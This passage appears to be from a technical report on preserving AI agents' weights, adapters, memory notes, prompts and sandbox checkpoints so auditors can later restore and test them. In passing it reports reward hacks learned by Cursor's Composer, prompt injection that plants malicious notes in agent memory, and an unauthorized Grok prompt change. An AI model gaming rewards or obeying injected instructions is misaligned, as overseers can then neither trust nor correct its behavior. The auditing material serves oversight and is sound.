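A company can avoid storing a trillion new numbers by training an adapter instead. *MinT*, the system for managing many adapters described earlier, keeps one copy of the base model loaded on the chips and a separate record for each trained behavior. The record gives the version of the base model, the adapter's rank, and the parts of the network the adapter changes. It also points to the latest training checkpoint, the practice sessions needed for later updates, and a list of adapter revisions.

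A revision is a copy of the adapter frozen at one training step, in the format that the serving software reads. A tester needs only the revision, but a developer who wants to continue training also needs the training checkpoint, which contains the optimizer's running averages and other temporary numbers. MinT stores the two separately. It makes a revision available only after writing an entry that lists the revision's finished files, so a crash cannot leave a damaged version that someone might load by mistake. Every test score is labeled with the revision that produced it, and an auditor would want the same kind of label from Cursor.

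Mind Lab, the company that develops MinT, built a catalog of one million adapter revisions without a build error and then checked 256 of them. If those were a random sample and all of them were sound, the share of bad files could still be as high as about 1.2 percent, or 12,000 files. An archive for audits would need to check every file, which a computer can do slowly in the background.

Mind Lab reports speed and size but not prices. Passing only the adapter from the training system to the serving system made that step 18.3 times faster for a four-billion-parameter model and 2.85 times faster for a 30-billion-parameter one. The smallest adapters, at rank 1, can be less than 1 percent of the size of the base model. An adapter that hasn't been used recently loads from shared storage when a request specifies it, so a tester could work through a year of revisions while loading the base model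 only once.

Adapters can be large in absolute terms. Mind Lab's *Macaron-V1* (2026) describes a family of agent models. The largest combines the 744-billion-parameter model GLM-5.2 with four adapters, for chat, agent work, coding and user interfaces. The release describes each adapter as having one billion parameters, but the files hold 7,688,042,496 values per adapter, or 15.4 gigabytes at two bytes per value. The table above uses this figure rather than the 2 gigabytes that one billion parameters would take up.

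On these numbers, an adapter is about as large as the difference between two full checkpoints, so storage costs are similar. Adapters have the advantage that each needs only the base model, so losing June's file doesn't affect July's. But a small set of extra parameters may not be able to learn everything that training all the weights could. Cursor has not published a comparison, so it is unclear how much of Composer's improvement an adapter could have achieved.

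### An old adapter on a new base

In the notation used earlier, training an adapter means finding $L$ and $R$ so that $X + LR$ does the job well. If the provider later changes the base by an amount $D$, the same adapter produces $X + D + LR$, even though it was trained without $D$. The adapter can't be applied if the new base has matrices of a different size, but if the sizes match, the model still runs and gives answers, which makes the mismatch harder to notice.

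Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ReLoRA* with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. They trained an adapter, continued training the base model on other text, and applied the old adapter to four successive versions of the updated base. On MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in many subjects, every combination scored lower than the original pair but higher than the model without an adapter.

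In another test, which involved sorting newsgroup posts by topic, the old adapter on an updated base got 35.6 percent right. When the researchers searched for a better balance, strengthening the adapter and weakening the base's update, accuracy rose to 77.2 percent. The adapter still contained much of what it had learned, but simply attaching it to the new base hid most of that.

A tester who put the March adapter on June's base could therefore get a weak result and wrongly conclude that the March agent lacked the ability. MinT guards against this by checking that an adapter matches the base before loading it. A customer who rents a model cannot make that check unless the provider reveals exactly which base weights are in use.

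Providers have a reason to move everyone to the new base. In an example from Xu and colleagues, retraining one adapter takes about four hours on a single chip, so a provider with 2,000 adapters needs 8,000 chip-hours for every base update. After that much retraining, it may see little point in keeping the old pairs. But the old base in Xu and colleagues' experiments is only about 16 gigabytes, which would cost about 32 cents a month to store.

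### Saving the model together with its scaffold

An adapter and its base cover only $A$ and $W$ in the list of parts. *Macaron-V1* uses pairs, each identifying a fixed copy of the model and a fixed configuration of the software around it. To create a new pair, the system tests experience from the previous one against rules set from outside, then uses that experience to search for better configurations and select training examples for the adapters. If a company keeps the pairs, test results and selected examples, a later reader can trace a change in behavior to the data behind it.

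One experiment illustrates why an agent's weights and scaffold should be saved together. Mind Lab kept the model frozen and searched only for better scaffold configurations, using 122 tasks that the system had failed in its original setup. For every task, the search found at least one configuration that solved it. Mind Lab also ran two of the configurations on all 122 tasks, and the better one solved 11. Mind Lab cautions that the phases of the search chose their tasks differently, so the result measures how much a wide search can find rather than how good any one agent became. Still, a tester with the frozen weights but the wrong configuration could have missed most of what the model was able to do.

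The full learning loop remains largely untested. The experiment covered only the search, with no training step, and Mind Lab says it is an open question whether improvement builds up over many generations. *Macaron-V1* is better evidence of how a company could organize its records than of what happens after a thousand rounds of the loop.

In its serving system, the chat adapter chooses which of the four adapters answers each message, but the customer sees only one model name. After answering, the chosen adapter writes a summary of up to 192 tokens, which the server stores for later turns and never sends to the customer. A customer who saved every message would therefore still lack the summaries that shaped later answers and the name of the adapter that wrote each answer.

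### Why saved training data is a poor substitute

A company could keep the training data and code and retrain an old checkpoint if someone asked for it. For Cursor, this would save little or no space. Each round uses billions of tokens, and a billion tokens take up about four gigabytes as plain text, so five billion would take up 20 gigabytes, about the size of the larger weight differences in the table. The data also consists of customers' code and conversations, which a company may have to delete.

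Each round depends on the earlier ones, so to recreate the 500th checkpoint, Cursor would have to repeat the 499 earlier updates in order, each with the reward program used at the time. That program changed at least twice, after the two reward hacks. Users were responding to the original checkpoints, so if the retrained model drifted from the original in round 50, the responses saved from round 51 would be reactions to a different model.

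Rerunning Composer 2's training would almost certainly produce some drift. The systems that generated practice sessions ran independently of those that updated the weights, and new weights could arrive in the middle of a session. Cursor's engineers also replaced parts of the running code without stopping the job, and some supporting services failed during training. Which data went into which update depended partly on how quickly machines in three regions finished their work, and a second run would not reproduce that timing.

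Small arithmetic differences add to the problem. Cursor found that using a faster, approximate form of division in one part of the calculation made training break down after roughly a hundred steps. That is an extreme case, but it shows that tiny rounding differences can grow over many updates. The same chips can also round differently from one run to the next, for reasons that a later experiment at the company Thinking Machines explains. MinT has a related gap with models that use sparse attention, which picks out a subset of earlier tokens to look at for each new one. MinT does not record every such choice, so it cannot reconstruct them all when it trains on a saved session.

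Retraining can therefore at best produce an approximate copy of the model, with a similar history and perhaps similar average scores. It is least reliable for the rare or odd habits that an investigator is most likely to ask about. Composer learned the broken-tool-call trick by chance during exploration, and a second training run might produce it later or not at all.

If Cursor kept the original checkpoint's pre-release CursorBench score, it could compare a retrained checkpoint's score with it. A clear mismatch would show that retraining had failed to reproduce the original. A match would be weaker evidence, because two models can be equally good at fixing bugs and still differ in whether they can write a working exploit.

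## Anthropic's Managed Agents: version histories for memory and configuration

Cursor holds the checkpoints for Composer, so its customers can go back to an earlier version only if Cursor lets them. An agent's notes and prompts are easier to keep because they are short text. Anthropic keeps a version history of each for companies that use Claude Managed Agents, a hosted service still in beta. The customer writes the agent's instructions and chooses its tools, while Anthropic runs the model and the scaffold. Anthropic also runs the sandbox unless the customer prefers to use its own machines.

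According to *Claude Managed Agents Memory Stores*, a set of third-party notes, memory for Managed Agents entered public beta on 28 April 2026, so the retailer's support agent could not have kept its notes there on 1 March. Suppose the retailer moved the agent to the service in July and copied its old notes across. On 20 September, the auditor wants to test the agent as it was at noon on 1 September, and so needs the notes and prompts from that moment.

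### Notes as files in the sandbox

A session (one run of the agent, which can last for many messages) starts with nothing from earlier sessions. To carry notes over, a customer creates a memory store, a collection of text files, and attaches it when starting the session. The store appears as a folder in the sandbox, and the agent opens, searches and edits the notes with the same tools it uses for other files. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* explains that the service adds only a short description of each store to the system prompt, with its location and any instructions from the customer, so the agent has to look in the folder to see the notes.

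A session can have up to eight stores. Each holds up to 10,000 notes, though the limit was still 2,000 in June. Anthropic also capped each note at 100 kB, or about 25,000 tokens, in June, and the third-party notes still listed that cap in October. A full store is therefore at most 1 GB. At the two cents per gigabyte per month assumed earlier, keeping a full copy of one store for every day of the year would cost $7.30 a month, so storage cost shouldn't stop a customer from keeping old notes.

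In Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, the Japanese company Rakuten reports that its agents made 97 percent fewer first-pass errors with memory, though neither company explains how Rakuten measured this.

Agents can write to a store unless the customer makes it read-only. In June Anthropic warned that a web page or customer message with hidden instructions could trick an agent into saving a malicious note that agents would trust in later sessions. An auditor who finds a strange note therefore needs to know where it came from.

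### What each change adds to the record

Whenever somebody creates, edits, renames or deletes a note, the service adds a version to the store's history. Except after a deletion, the version contains the note's full text after the change, its path (folder and file name), the time, the author, and a hash (a short fingerprint computed from the text). Saving the same text again adds no version. According to Anthropic's *Memory Versions*, only redaction can alter an existing version.

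If the agent made the change, the version lists the session as its author, but not the person or program that started the session. For example, if the history contains a note telling the agent to split large refunds, the auditor can look up the session in which the agent wrote it and see which customer's ticket the agent was handling.

Version timestamps are less exact for customers who run their own sandboxes, because the agent works on a local copy of the memory store. By default, this copy syncs at most once every 15 seconds and again when the session ends. A version's timestamp may therefore be slightly later than the agent's edit, and if the agent rewrites a note twice between syncs, the history may not include the first rewrite.

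### Rebuilding the notes as they stood on 1 September

Anthropic has no command that restores a whole store to a past date. To undo a change to one note, a customer fetches the old text and writes it back. The auditor should not do this to the live store, because customers are still using the agent, so the old notes go into a new one:

1. Look up sessions from 1 September to see which stores they used.
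2. List every version written up to noon that day. The API can filter by time and returns the newest versions first, as Anthropic's *메모리 버전 목록 조회*, the Korean edition of its reference page on listing versions, explains.
3. Group the versions by the note's ID and take the newest in each group. The path won't do, because a note can move to another folder, whereas Anthropic's *Memories* confirms that its ID stays the same.
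4. Drop the note if its newest version is a deletion.
5. Write the remaining texts into a new store, at the paths they had on 1 September.

The table applies these steps to five invented notes.

| Note | Up to noon on 1 September | Later | In the rebuilt store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large refunds | Written 28 August: "send to a manager" | Rewritten 10 September: "split into small credits" | The 28 August text |
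| Disputes | Written 23 August in the main folder | Moved to an archive folder 5 September | The 23 August text, in the main folder |
| Holiday hours | Written 24 August | Deleted 8 September | The 24 August text |
| Courier delays | Written 25 August, deleted 30 August | No change | Left out |
| Returns form | Not yet written | Written 12 September | Left out |

Copying the live store on 20 September would have given the auditor the instruction to split refunds but not the holiday hours. With both stores, the auditor can also swap single notes between them to find out which note makes the agent split refunds.

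The API returns at most 20 versions with their text per request, so a short script needs at least 500 requests to rebuild a full store of 10,000 notes. The auditor should also give the new store the old one's name and description, because the name determines the folder's path in the sandbox and the description goes into the system prompt. The version history doesn't include these two fields, so the retailer has to keep its own record of them.

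Each test run needs a fresh copy of the rebuilt store. Read-only access would protect the store from new notes, but the agent's writes would then fail, which did not happen to the original agent.

### Gaps in the history

Anthropic may delete old versions after 30 days, and it counts from the day somebody wrote the version, not the day somebody replaced it. Let note $i$ have versions written at times $t_{i,1} < t_{i,2} < \dots$, and let $T$ be the date the auditor wants. The version needed is number

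$$k_i = \max\{\,j : t_{i,j} \le T\,\}.$$

If the auditor looks on day $N$, Anthropic guarantees that this version still exists only if

$$N - t_{i,k_i} \le 30 \text{ days},$$

or if it is among the recent versions of a note that still exists. Anthropic keeps those whatever their age, but does not say how many count as recent.

All the versions in the table pass this test on 20 September. If the agent had written the holiday hours on 10 July, though, the text would be 72 days old, and the exception for recent versions would no longer apply because the agent deleted the note on 8 September. The auditor would find a record of the deletion but perhaps not the text, even though the note was in use less than three weeks earlier. An agent can delete any note it can write to, so tidying its folder could remove the only copy of an old instruction it had been following.

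Customers can avoid this by exporting versions through the API. Each version lasts at least 30 days after it is written, so a job that runs every four weeks would export them all, unless somebody redacts one or deletes the store between runs. A daily job would leave more time to recover from a failed run. The retailer could save each export in git, as Springdrift does with its agents' memory, and go back to any saved date.

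Redaction leaves a different gap, because a customer can permanently remove the contents of an old version, for example to get rid of a leaked password or to meet a user's deletion request. The time and author remain, but the text, path, size and hash disappear. The auditor then knows that a note existed on 1 September but not what it was about. Without the hash, nobody can check whether a text found in a backup is the right one. Agents cannot redact anything, and nobody can redact the current text of a note until they replace it or delete the note.

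Suppose the redacted note contained a customer's name and a lesson about refunds. If the retailer saves a new version without the name before redacting the old one, the lesson is kept, and the auditor can use the edited text in place of the original. The retailer also has to remove the name from its exports, because redaction in Anthropic's system does not change them.

Deleting a whole store is worse, because all its notes and their versions become irretrievable, according to Anthropic's *Memory Stores*. Archiving is a better choice for a retailer that expects questions later. It makes the store permanently read-only and keeps new sessions from using it.

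### Consolidation into a new store

Over many sessions, an agent's notes fill up with duplicates and contradictions. Anthropic's *Dreams* describes a feature, still in research preview, for cleaning them up. In a dream, a Claude model reads one memory store and the transcripts of up to 100 past sessions, then produces a new store. It merges duplicates, replaces outdated entries with the latest value, and adds insights from the transcripts. This takes a few minutes to a few hours. The old store stays unchanged, and the customer decides whether to switch to the new one.

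The new store has its own history, and the old versions stay with the old store. If the dream merges five notes about refunds into one, the auditor can trace the merged note's versions to the dream but not directly to the five support sessions where the agent learned those lessons. To find those sessions, the auditor has to read the dream's transcript, which Anthropic keeps after the job ends, and then look up the five notes in the old store. Anthropic suggests archiving or deleting the old store after the switch, but if it is deleted, the auditor can no longer look up those notes.

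Replacing old values also removes facts that a tester may need. If the notes recorded an approval limit of $100 until June and $200 since then, the new store may contain only the $200 limit. A tester who copies that store to study the agent's behavior in May would test an agent with the wrong rule.

The insights a dream draws from transcripts also matter, because an agent may gain an ability from a note that was not written during any support session. An auditor looking for the day a behavior began should check the dates of dreams as well as changes to the prompt. The retailer can see the model, instructions and inputs used for a dream, but running the dream again would probably produce different notes, so the retailer needs to keep the memory store itself.

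### Which notes the model read

The rebuilt store contains everything the agent could have read on 1 September, but it does not show which notes the agent opened while handling a particular ticket, because the history records only writes.

The reads are in the session's event history, which contains each tool call and its result. Anthropic's *Session event stream* shows how to list only those events. The results matter as much as the calls, because an agent may search the whole folder for "refund" and get back one line from each of forty notes without opening any of them. Anthropic keeps a session's history until the customer deletes the session. According to Anthropic's *Inspect sessions and track usage*, developers can also read the history in a web viewer, which lists the attached stores and the session's changes to them.

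The events still do not give the exact text that went into each model call. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* says that the service stores the event log separately from the model's context window (the text the model receives as input). On long tasks, the scaffold may summarize earlier messages or drop old tool results before calling the model. If the agent read "send to a manager" early in a long session, it may have had only a summary of that note when it paid the refund. The auditor can see from the log that the agent read the note, but not whether the instruction was still in the context window when the agent paid.

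### Versions of prompts and tool settings

Managed Agents also keeps versions of an agent's configuration, which includes the model's name, the system prompt, the tools, the skills and the MCP servers (outside services that the agent reaches through a common connection standard). The first configuration is version 1, and each update that changes something adds another version. Customers can list all the versions, and Anthropic's *Define your agent* mentions no time limit like the one for notes.

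A customer can pin a session to one version, so that it runs with that configuration even if the agent has changed since. A session started with only the agent's ID uses the latest version, according to Anthropic's *Start a session*.

*Managed Agents tutorial* (Nowicki, 2026) tests two versions of a prompt for an agent that sends support tickets to the right team. On 20 tickets, five for each of four teams, version 1 got 19 right. Version 2 added a rule that any ticket mentioning API usage or rate limits should go to the platform team. Customers with billing questions also mention usage, and correctly routed billing tickets fell from four to two, while the other teams' results stayed the same. Nowicki then pinned the billing tickets to version 1 and got four right again. Five tickets are too few to measure how much harm the rule did, but the example shows that restoring an old prompt takes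 little work when the service has kept it.

The service has no approval step for updates. Anyone with a key to the retailer's workspace can change the prompt, and new sessions without a pinned version will use the changed prompt. Nowicki recommends that companies always pin a version in their live systems and review any change to the pinned number. Auditors can then also find the date of each switch in the retailer's own records.

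In Snowflake's *Cortex Agent versioning*, by contrast, developers edit a live version of the agent and choose when to save an unchangeable copy, called a named version. They can direct customers to an alias such as "production" and later point the alias at another version. If nobody saves an edit, there is no named version of it to go back to. If a log records only the alias, an auditor can't tell from it which version ran, much as with "chat-latest" for OpenAI's models.

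### Changes that get no version number

A session pinned to version 1 can still behave differently from last month's sessions, because the configuration covers only part of what the agent depends on.

The customer can override the model, prompt, tools, MCP servers or skills for one session without creating a new version. The session keeps the original version number, but its record contains the configuration it ran with, so the auditor should rely on that record rather than the version number. Developers can also add instructions during a session, and these appear only in the event history.

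The configuration describes tools but does not contain all of their code. When the agent calls a custom tool, such as the retailer's refund program, the retailer's computers run it and return the result. If the retailer changes the program to accept larger refunds, the agent's version number stays the same. An MCP server can also change without notice, because someone else may run it.

The sandbox's settings, which include its software packages and network access, have no version history. Anthropic's *Cloud environment setup* advises customers who change these settings often to keep their own record. Customers can request a specific release of each package; otherwise, a sandbox built today may contain newer software than one built on 1 September. The service saves the sandbox's files when a session goes idle, but saving a full sandbox raises other problems.

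Customers also cannot pin the version of Anthropic's scaffold, since the configuration has no setting for it. Anthropic designed the service so that it could replace the scaffold without disturbing the rest, but a new scaffold can change what an agent achieves. The company found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early when its context window was nearly full, and added context resets to the scaffold to prevent this. Claude Opus 4.5 did not stop early, so it did not need the resets. If Anthropic had removed them for every model, an agent still using Sonnet 4.5 would have become worse at long tasks with no change to its weights, prompt or notes.

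An old version also cannot run if Anthropic has retired its model. New sessions cannot use an archived agent, so the auditor first has to copy the old configuration into a new agent.

### The change to Grok's system prompt

On 14 May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began answering unrelated posts on X with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said that someone had changed Grok's prompt without authorization at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, bypassing the company's review process. The change was an instruction to give a particular answer on a political topic. xAI did not name the person or quote the new text in its statement.

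The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub so that the public could examine every change. It also promised extra checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock.

xAI evidently had some internal record, because it could date the change almost to the minute. Outsiders had only its description. To find out whether the instruction alone caused the remarks, a tester would need its exact wording and the Grok model of that day, and could then run the model with and without it.

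If xAI had run Grok on a service like Managed Agents, the change to its prompt would have created a new version automatically, and xAI could have retrieved the old prompt by its version number. The service would not have stopped the change, since it has no approval step. It might not have recorded who made it either, because Anthropic lists an author for each version of a note but shows no such field in its example of an agent's configuration. Publishing prompts, unlike keeping a private history, lets outsiders spot a bad change, although they have to trust that the published text is the one in use.

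### Memory that depends on an embedding model

Claude finds notes in a Managed Agents store by checking file names and searching the text, so a rebuilt store needs only the files and their paths. In other systems, a separate search program picks the notes. Microsoft, for example, offers a memory search tool for agents and stores each user's memories under a separate label called a scope. A tester who restores such a store has to search under the same label, or the agent will find another user's memories or none.

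Many of these search programs use a vector database. An embedding model turns each note $m$ into a list of numbers, $f(m)$, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. When the agent asks a question $q$, the program turns that into numbers too and scores each note by

$$\text{sim}(q, m) = \frac{f(q) \cdot f(m)}{\lVert f(q) \rVert \, \lVert f(m) \rVert}.$$

It then gives the agent the few notes with the highest scores.

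Changing the embedding model changes $f$ and therefore which notes the agent gets. Suppose a customer wants a large refund and the program returns only the best match. With the old embedding model, the note "send to a manager" scores 0.81 and "split into small credits" scores 0.78, so the agent sends the request to a manager. With a new one, the scores are 0.76 and 0.80, so the agent splits the refund. The numbers are invented, but the retailer's agent could change its behavior this way without anyone editing a note.

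A tester who saves the old embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the notes, also needs the old embedding model. The tester will ask new questions, and only that model can turn them into numbers comparable with the stored ones. If a provider hosts the model and has retired it, the tester has to process all the notes again with another model and accept a different ranking. The embeddings take up little space. If each contains 1,536 four-byte numbers, 10,000 notes need about 61 MB.

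The retailer would also have to save the search index. Large vector databases build an index so that they don't have to compare a question with every note. The index finds likely matches quickly but sometimes misses the best one. Which notes it misses can depend on the order in which the program added them, so a rebuilt index may return different notes even with the same embedding model. The IETF's *PAMSPEC* (2026), a proposal for agent memory that is not an internet standard, includes descriptions of search indexes in the state a system should store, along with the memories, their versions and snapshots. The retailer would also need to save the search settings, such as how many notes the program returns and the lowest score it accepts.

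## Inspect's checkpoints and the parts of a running agent they leave out

Managed Agents can return the support agent's notes and prompt as they were on 1 September. An agent partway through a job also has an unfinished conversation, working files and running programs. Inspect, the open-source evaluation software of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), periodically saves some of these so that a test lasting hours or days can continue after a crash.

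Suppose the retailer uses Inspect to test its support agent on a long job, settling 300 disputed orders with a test copy of the payment system. The agent loads the orders into a Python session, starts a report in its home folder and credits the first twelve orders. Then the machine runs out of memory.

### What Inspect saves and how a run resumes

Inspect calls one attempt at a test task a sample. According to UK AISI's *Agent Checkpointing*, each checkpoint saves the sample's event history and store (data that the agent and its tools share during the run), the agent's messages and any other variables its code has registered, and the files in chosen sandbox directories. It leaves out the memory of running programs, tools that are still working, and changes to outside systems.

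By default, Inspect takes a checkpoint each time the sample has used another 500,000 tokens. Developers can instead set the interval in turns or minutes. Inspect always waits for the current turn to end, so a ten-minute command delays the checkpoint by up to ten minutes. It writes the data first and then a small file that marks the checkpoint as complete. If the machine crashes between the two steps, Inspect ignores the unfinished checkpoint.

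To resume, Inspect finds the latest complete checkpoint, starts a fresh sandbox, runs the sandbox's setup script and copies in the saved files. It then restores the agent's registered variables, the store and the event history, and the agent takes its next turn.

Inspect also restores the count of tokens, time and money already used, so the agent does not get a second full budget. It does not restore limits that apply to only part of a run. In a capability test, an agent with extra budget may finish a task on which the original would have run out.

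### Using a crash-recovery tool for an audit

An auditor could start the agent from a checkpoint, give it a refund above the approval limit instead of the original next message, and watch what it does. The agent would have the conversation and files it had at that moment, which a fresh copy would lack. Inspect resumes only from the latest checkpoint, so the auditor would need extra code to start from an earlier one. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) restores the conversation and working files together from any recorded step, and reuses the model's logged answers instead of generating them again.

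Some of Inspect's defaults suit crash recovery better than an audit. Inspect deletes a run's checkpoints once the run succeeds, unless the developer sets retention to "retain". By default it saves only the home directory, and any directories a developer lists replace the home directory instead of adding to it. It never saves folders named .cache. If a checkpoint fails, Inspect logs a warning and continues the run, so a long run may end with no usable checkpoint.

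METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, runs Inspect on its own platform with different defaults. According to METR's *Checkpointing & resume*, checkpointing is off until the tester turns it on, and then runs every ten minutes. The platform saves no sandbox files unless the task names the directories to save. An agent restored from a checkpoint without those files would have a record of starting the report on the disputed orders, but not the report file itself. METR keeps the checkpoints after the run until somebody deletes them, which an auditor needs.

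METR also lets testers change the scoring rules before resuming a finished run. A tester who later thinks of a better way to spot split refunds could rescore the old work without rerunning the agent. Changing the agent's code or the list of saved directories breaks the restore.

Other systems differ widely in how long they keep checkpoints. Hermes, a general-purpose agent, keeps at most 20 per project by default and skips files over 10 MB, while the coding agent Cline sets no limit. Sprites, a commercial sandbox host, takes automatic checkpoints in the background but removes older ones over time.

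### Restored agents that mix two dates

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, describe what a restore produces when a checkpoint covers only some of an agent's parts. In the notation used earlier, let $K$ be the set of parts that the checkpoint covers and $t$ the time it was taken. Part $i$ of the rebuilt agent is then

$$\hat{Z}^{(i)} = \begin{cases} Z_t^{(i)} & \text{if } i \in K \\ \rho_i & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

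where $\rho_i$ is whatever that part happens to be when the tester restores the agent. For the Python session, $\rho_i$ is nothing, because the session ended with the crash. For the payment system, $\rho_i$ is its current state, including all twelve credits.

To see how often this matters, Wu and colleagues ran 347 benchmark tasks on each of five systems, restored a random checkpoint from every run and repeated the steps after it. They counted a problem only if the affected state could change the task's outcome. The percentages below come from their counts.

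| System | What a checkpoint covers | Runs missing needed state | Runs with parts from different moments | Runs that went differently when repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Conversation and workflow progress | 86% | 0% | 66% |
| CrewAI | Conversation and workflow progress | 95% | 0% | 80% |
| Hermes | Project files and the last conversation turn | 73% | 69% | 63% |
| Cline | Project files and task history | 82% | 72% | 79% |
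| E2B | All files and memory in the sandbox | 0% | 0% | 50% |

The comparison favors E2B, a sandbox service, because Wu and colleagues took its snapshots after every tool call and mostly let the other systems follow their own schedules. Still, E2B copies the whole sandbox at once, so its zeros are to be expected. The study did not include Inspect, which saves the conversation and the files at the same turn boundary. That should avoid most of the mismatches found in Hermes and Cline, but Inspect would still miss running programs.

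Half of the E2B runs went differently when repeated, even though nothing inside the sandbox was missing, mostly because of the model's randomness.

### Files without their processes

After the crash, the support agent's conversation still contains its message that the 300 orders are loaded, but the Python session that held them is gone. A capable agent would see the error and load them again. An agent with few turns left might fail a job that the original would have finished, and a tester could mistake the failure for a lack of ability.

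A different mismatch arises when a tool rolls back only the files while the sandbox keeps running. The Python session then still holds orders from the newer version of a file, and the agent may credit an order that the file no longer lists. If a tool rolls back only the process, the session's memory reflects older versions of the files, and its next save may overwrite newer work. In *DeltaBox*, Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) built a sandbox that always saves and restores files and processes together.

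DeltaBox is fast because it copies only what has changed. In Dong and colleagues' tests, each step changed an average of 12.2 percent of the agent's process memory and about 0.005 percent of its files.

DeltaBox stores files in a stack of layers. At a checkpoint, it freezes the top layer, which contains the latest changes, and puts an empty layer above it for new ones. To restore a checkpoint, it switches the sandbox back to the older stack.

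DeltaBox saves a process's memory using fork, an operating-system call that duplicates a running process. The duplicate shares memory with the original until one of them changes something, so creating it takes little time. DeltaBox freezes the duplicate and keeps it as a template. In the background, it also writes the memory to disk with CRIU, an existing tool for saving Linux processes.

DeltaBox does all this between actions, while the agent's program is idle, waiting for the model, so the files and memory are from the same moment. On a rollback, it puts the older files in place before letting the restored process continue.

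Dong and colleagues tested DeltaBox on software-repair tasks in which the agent tried several routes and often went back. Their results, averaged over all checkpoints and rollbacks, were:

| Method | Checkpoint | Rollback |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaBox, from a template in memory | 10.83 ms | 1.86 ms |
| DeltaBox, from the copy on disk | 10.83 ms | 9.29 ms |
| E2B, on the researchers' own server | 1,072 ms | 425 ms |
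| Copying the files and running all earlier commands again | 313 ms | 14,221 ms |

The agent never had to wait for a DeltaBox checkpoint, because the model took longer to answer.

An auditor who restores one agent after six months can wait 14 seconds. Speed matters more during the original run, because fast saving lets a company save the agent after every action without slowing it down. But the template exists only in the memory of the machine that ran the agent, so a later audit would have to rely on the copies on disk. DeltaBox deletes copies that its search can no longer return to, and Dong and colleagues do not report restoring a copy on another machine. DeltaBox also does not save the sandbox's operating-system kernel or files outside the task's code repository.

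Memory copies are much larger than notes. A sandbox with 8 GB of memory, the size in Dong and colleagues' tests, would produce 2,920 GB of full copies in a year if saved once a day. At the two cents per gigabyte per month assumed earlier, storing a year's copies would cost about $58 a month. That is cheap for one agent, but a company with a thousand such sandboxes would pay about $58,000 a month unless it saved only the changes between copies.

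Some agents do not need a memory copy. *TenonAgent* (Zhang, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) frees memory by removing idle sandboxes and rebuilding them later from a base image and saved files. Before removing a sandbox, it checks that the agent has left nothing it needs in a running program or open connection, such as a command-line session or a background service, and it keeps the sandbox if the check fails. The retailer could run the same check at each Inspect checkpoint and record the result, so the auditor would know which checkpoints are complete without the memory.

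### Outside services that keep their changes

If the agent's last checkpoint came after the seventh credit, the resumed conversation lists seven credits, but the payment system has recorded twelve. The agent may then credit five orders a second time.

Ordinary software avoids this by giving each request a unique number, so that the service recognizes a repeat. A restored agent writes its request again and may choose a new number. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) found duplicate transactions in all ten restored runs against simulated services, and in none of ten runs without a restore. Changing the order in which the agent acts and saves does not solve the problem. Wu and colleagues interrupted 96 workflows between an outside action and the record of it. After the restore, 90 of the workflows repeated or skipped an action when the action came first, and 93 did when the record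 came first.

These failures were rare in Wu and colleagues' benchmark runs, at 2.3 percent, but few of those tasks changed anything outside the sandbox. A support agent that issues refunds makes such changes all day. The auditor should therefore never give a restored agent the keys to the live payment system. This is easy on METR's platform, which does not store keys and requires the tester to supply them when resuming.

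Planarian, the runtime described earlier that records an undo step for each database change, can restore a remote database to the same point as the sandbox. Guo and colleagues put a proxy program between the agent and the database. When the agent sends a command in SQL, the standard database language, the proxy adds a step before it that saves the rows about to change and a step after it that saves the identifiers of any affected rows. The database runs all three as a single transaction, so either all of them take effect or none do. The proxy undoes a deletion or an edit by writing the old rows back, and undoes an addition by deleting the new rows.

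Each Planarian checkpoint also records how many requests the proxy has handled. To roll back to the seventh credit, the proxy would undo the twelfth, then the eleventh, and so on down to the eighth. Planarian then restores the files and finally the running processes.

Guo and colleagues replayed recorded requests from 50 database tasks, with a checkpoint after each one, and found that Planarian added 3 percent to the total time. On nine system-administration tasks without a remote database, it added 1 percent, compared with 20 percent for a method that saved a full copy of the sandbox each time. The prototype can undo changes only in SQL databases, and no undo step can unsend an email to a customer.

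Planarian also cannot undo changes made before the retailer installed the proxy. Some databases, such as Neon and Dolt, can create a separate branch from an earlier state, so the auditor could test the agent on a branch of the March data while customers keep using the current data. The auditor would still have to simulate a payment system that belongs to another company, as OpenAI simulates tools when it reruns recorded conversations.

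The simulated services should also have the right date. Wu and colleagues found 1,357 phrases in their runs whose meaning depended on when or where the agent read them, most often "now" and "current state". If a March conversation contains the instruction to refund "current orders", an agent restored in September may look up the wrong ones.

A rollback tool can also make an agent more capable. Planarian let a game-playing agent return to an earlier point after losing. The agent scored 15 times as high with it as without it in a Mario game, and 1.4 times as high in two other games. Some of the gain did not come from going back, since an agent that took checkpoints but never returned to them also scored higher than the agent without checkpoints. Zhuang and colleagues found that agents that could rewind finished more of 82 long engineering tasks than agents that carried on or started over. If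 the March agent had such a tool, the restored one needs it too.

### Conversations on the provider's server

Inspect saves the agent's messages because the scaffold holds them. Some model services, such as OpenAI's Responses API, let the scaffold send only the newest message and an ID for the previous response. The provider then looks up the rest of the conversation on its own servers.

Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit for building agents, has changed how it handles these IDs. An older reference page, *strands.experimental.checkpoint.checkpoint*, warned that the toolkit's experimental checkpoints left out the response ID and did not support OpenAI models used this way. According to Strands Agents' *Snapshots*, the toolkit's snapshots do include the ID, in a field for the model provider's state.

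Saving the ID helps only as long as the provider keeps the conversation it refers to. A retailer that wants to restore sessions months later should also save the full text of every message. The saved text may still be incomplete, because the provider's copy can include reasoning that the model produced and the application never received.

In Strands, an auditor can also end up testing an agent with the wrong system prompt. The standard "session" snapshot leaves out the system prompt in the Python version, though the TypeScript version includes it. Loading a snapshot restores only the fields it contains and leaves the agent's other fields unchanged. If the auditor loads a March snapshot into the September Python agent, the agent will have March's conversation but September's refund policy. The retailer can include the system prompt with one extra setting, but it has to do so when it takes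 the snapshot in March.

### Versions of the scaffold and its tools

Inspect's checkpoints do not include the agent's code. Whoever resumes the run has to supply it, and the code has to match.

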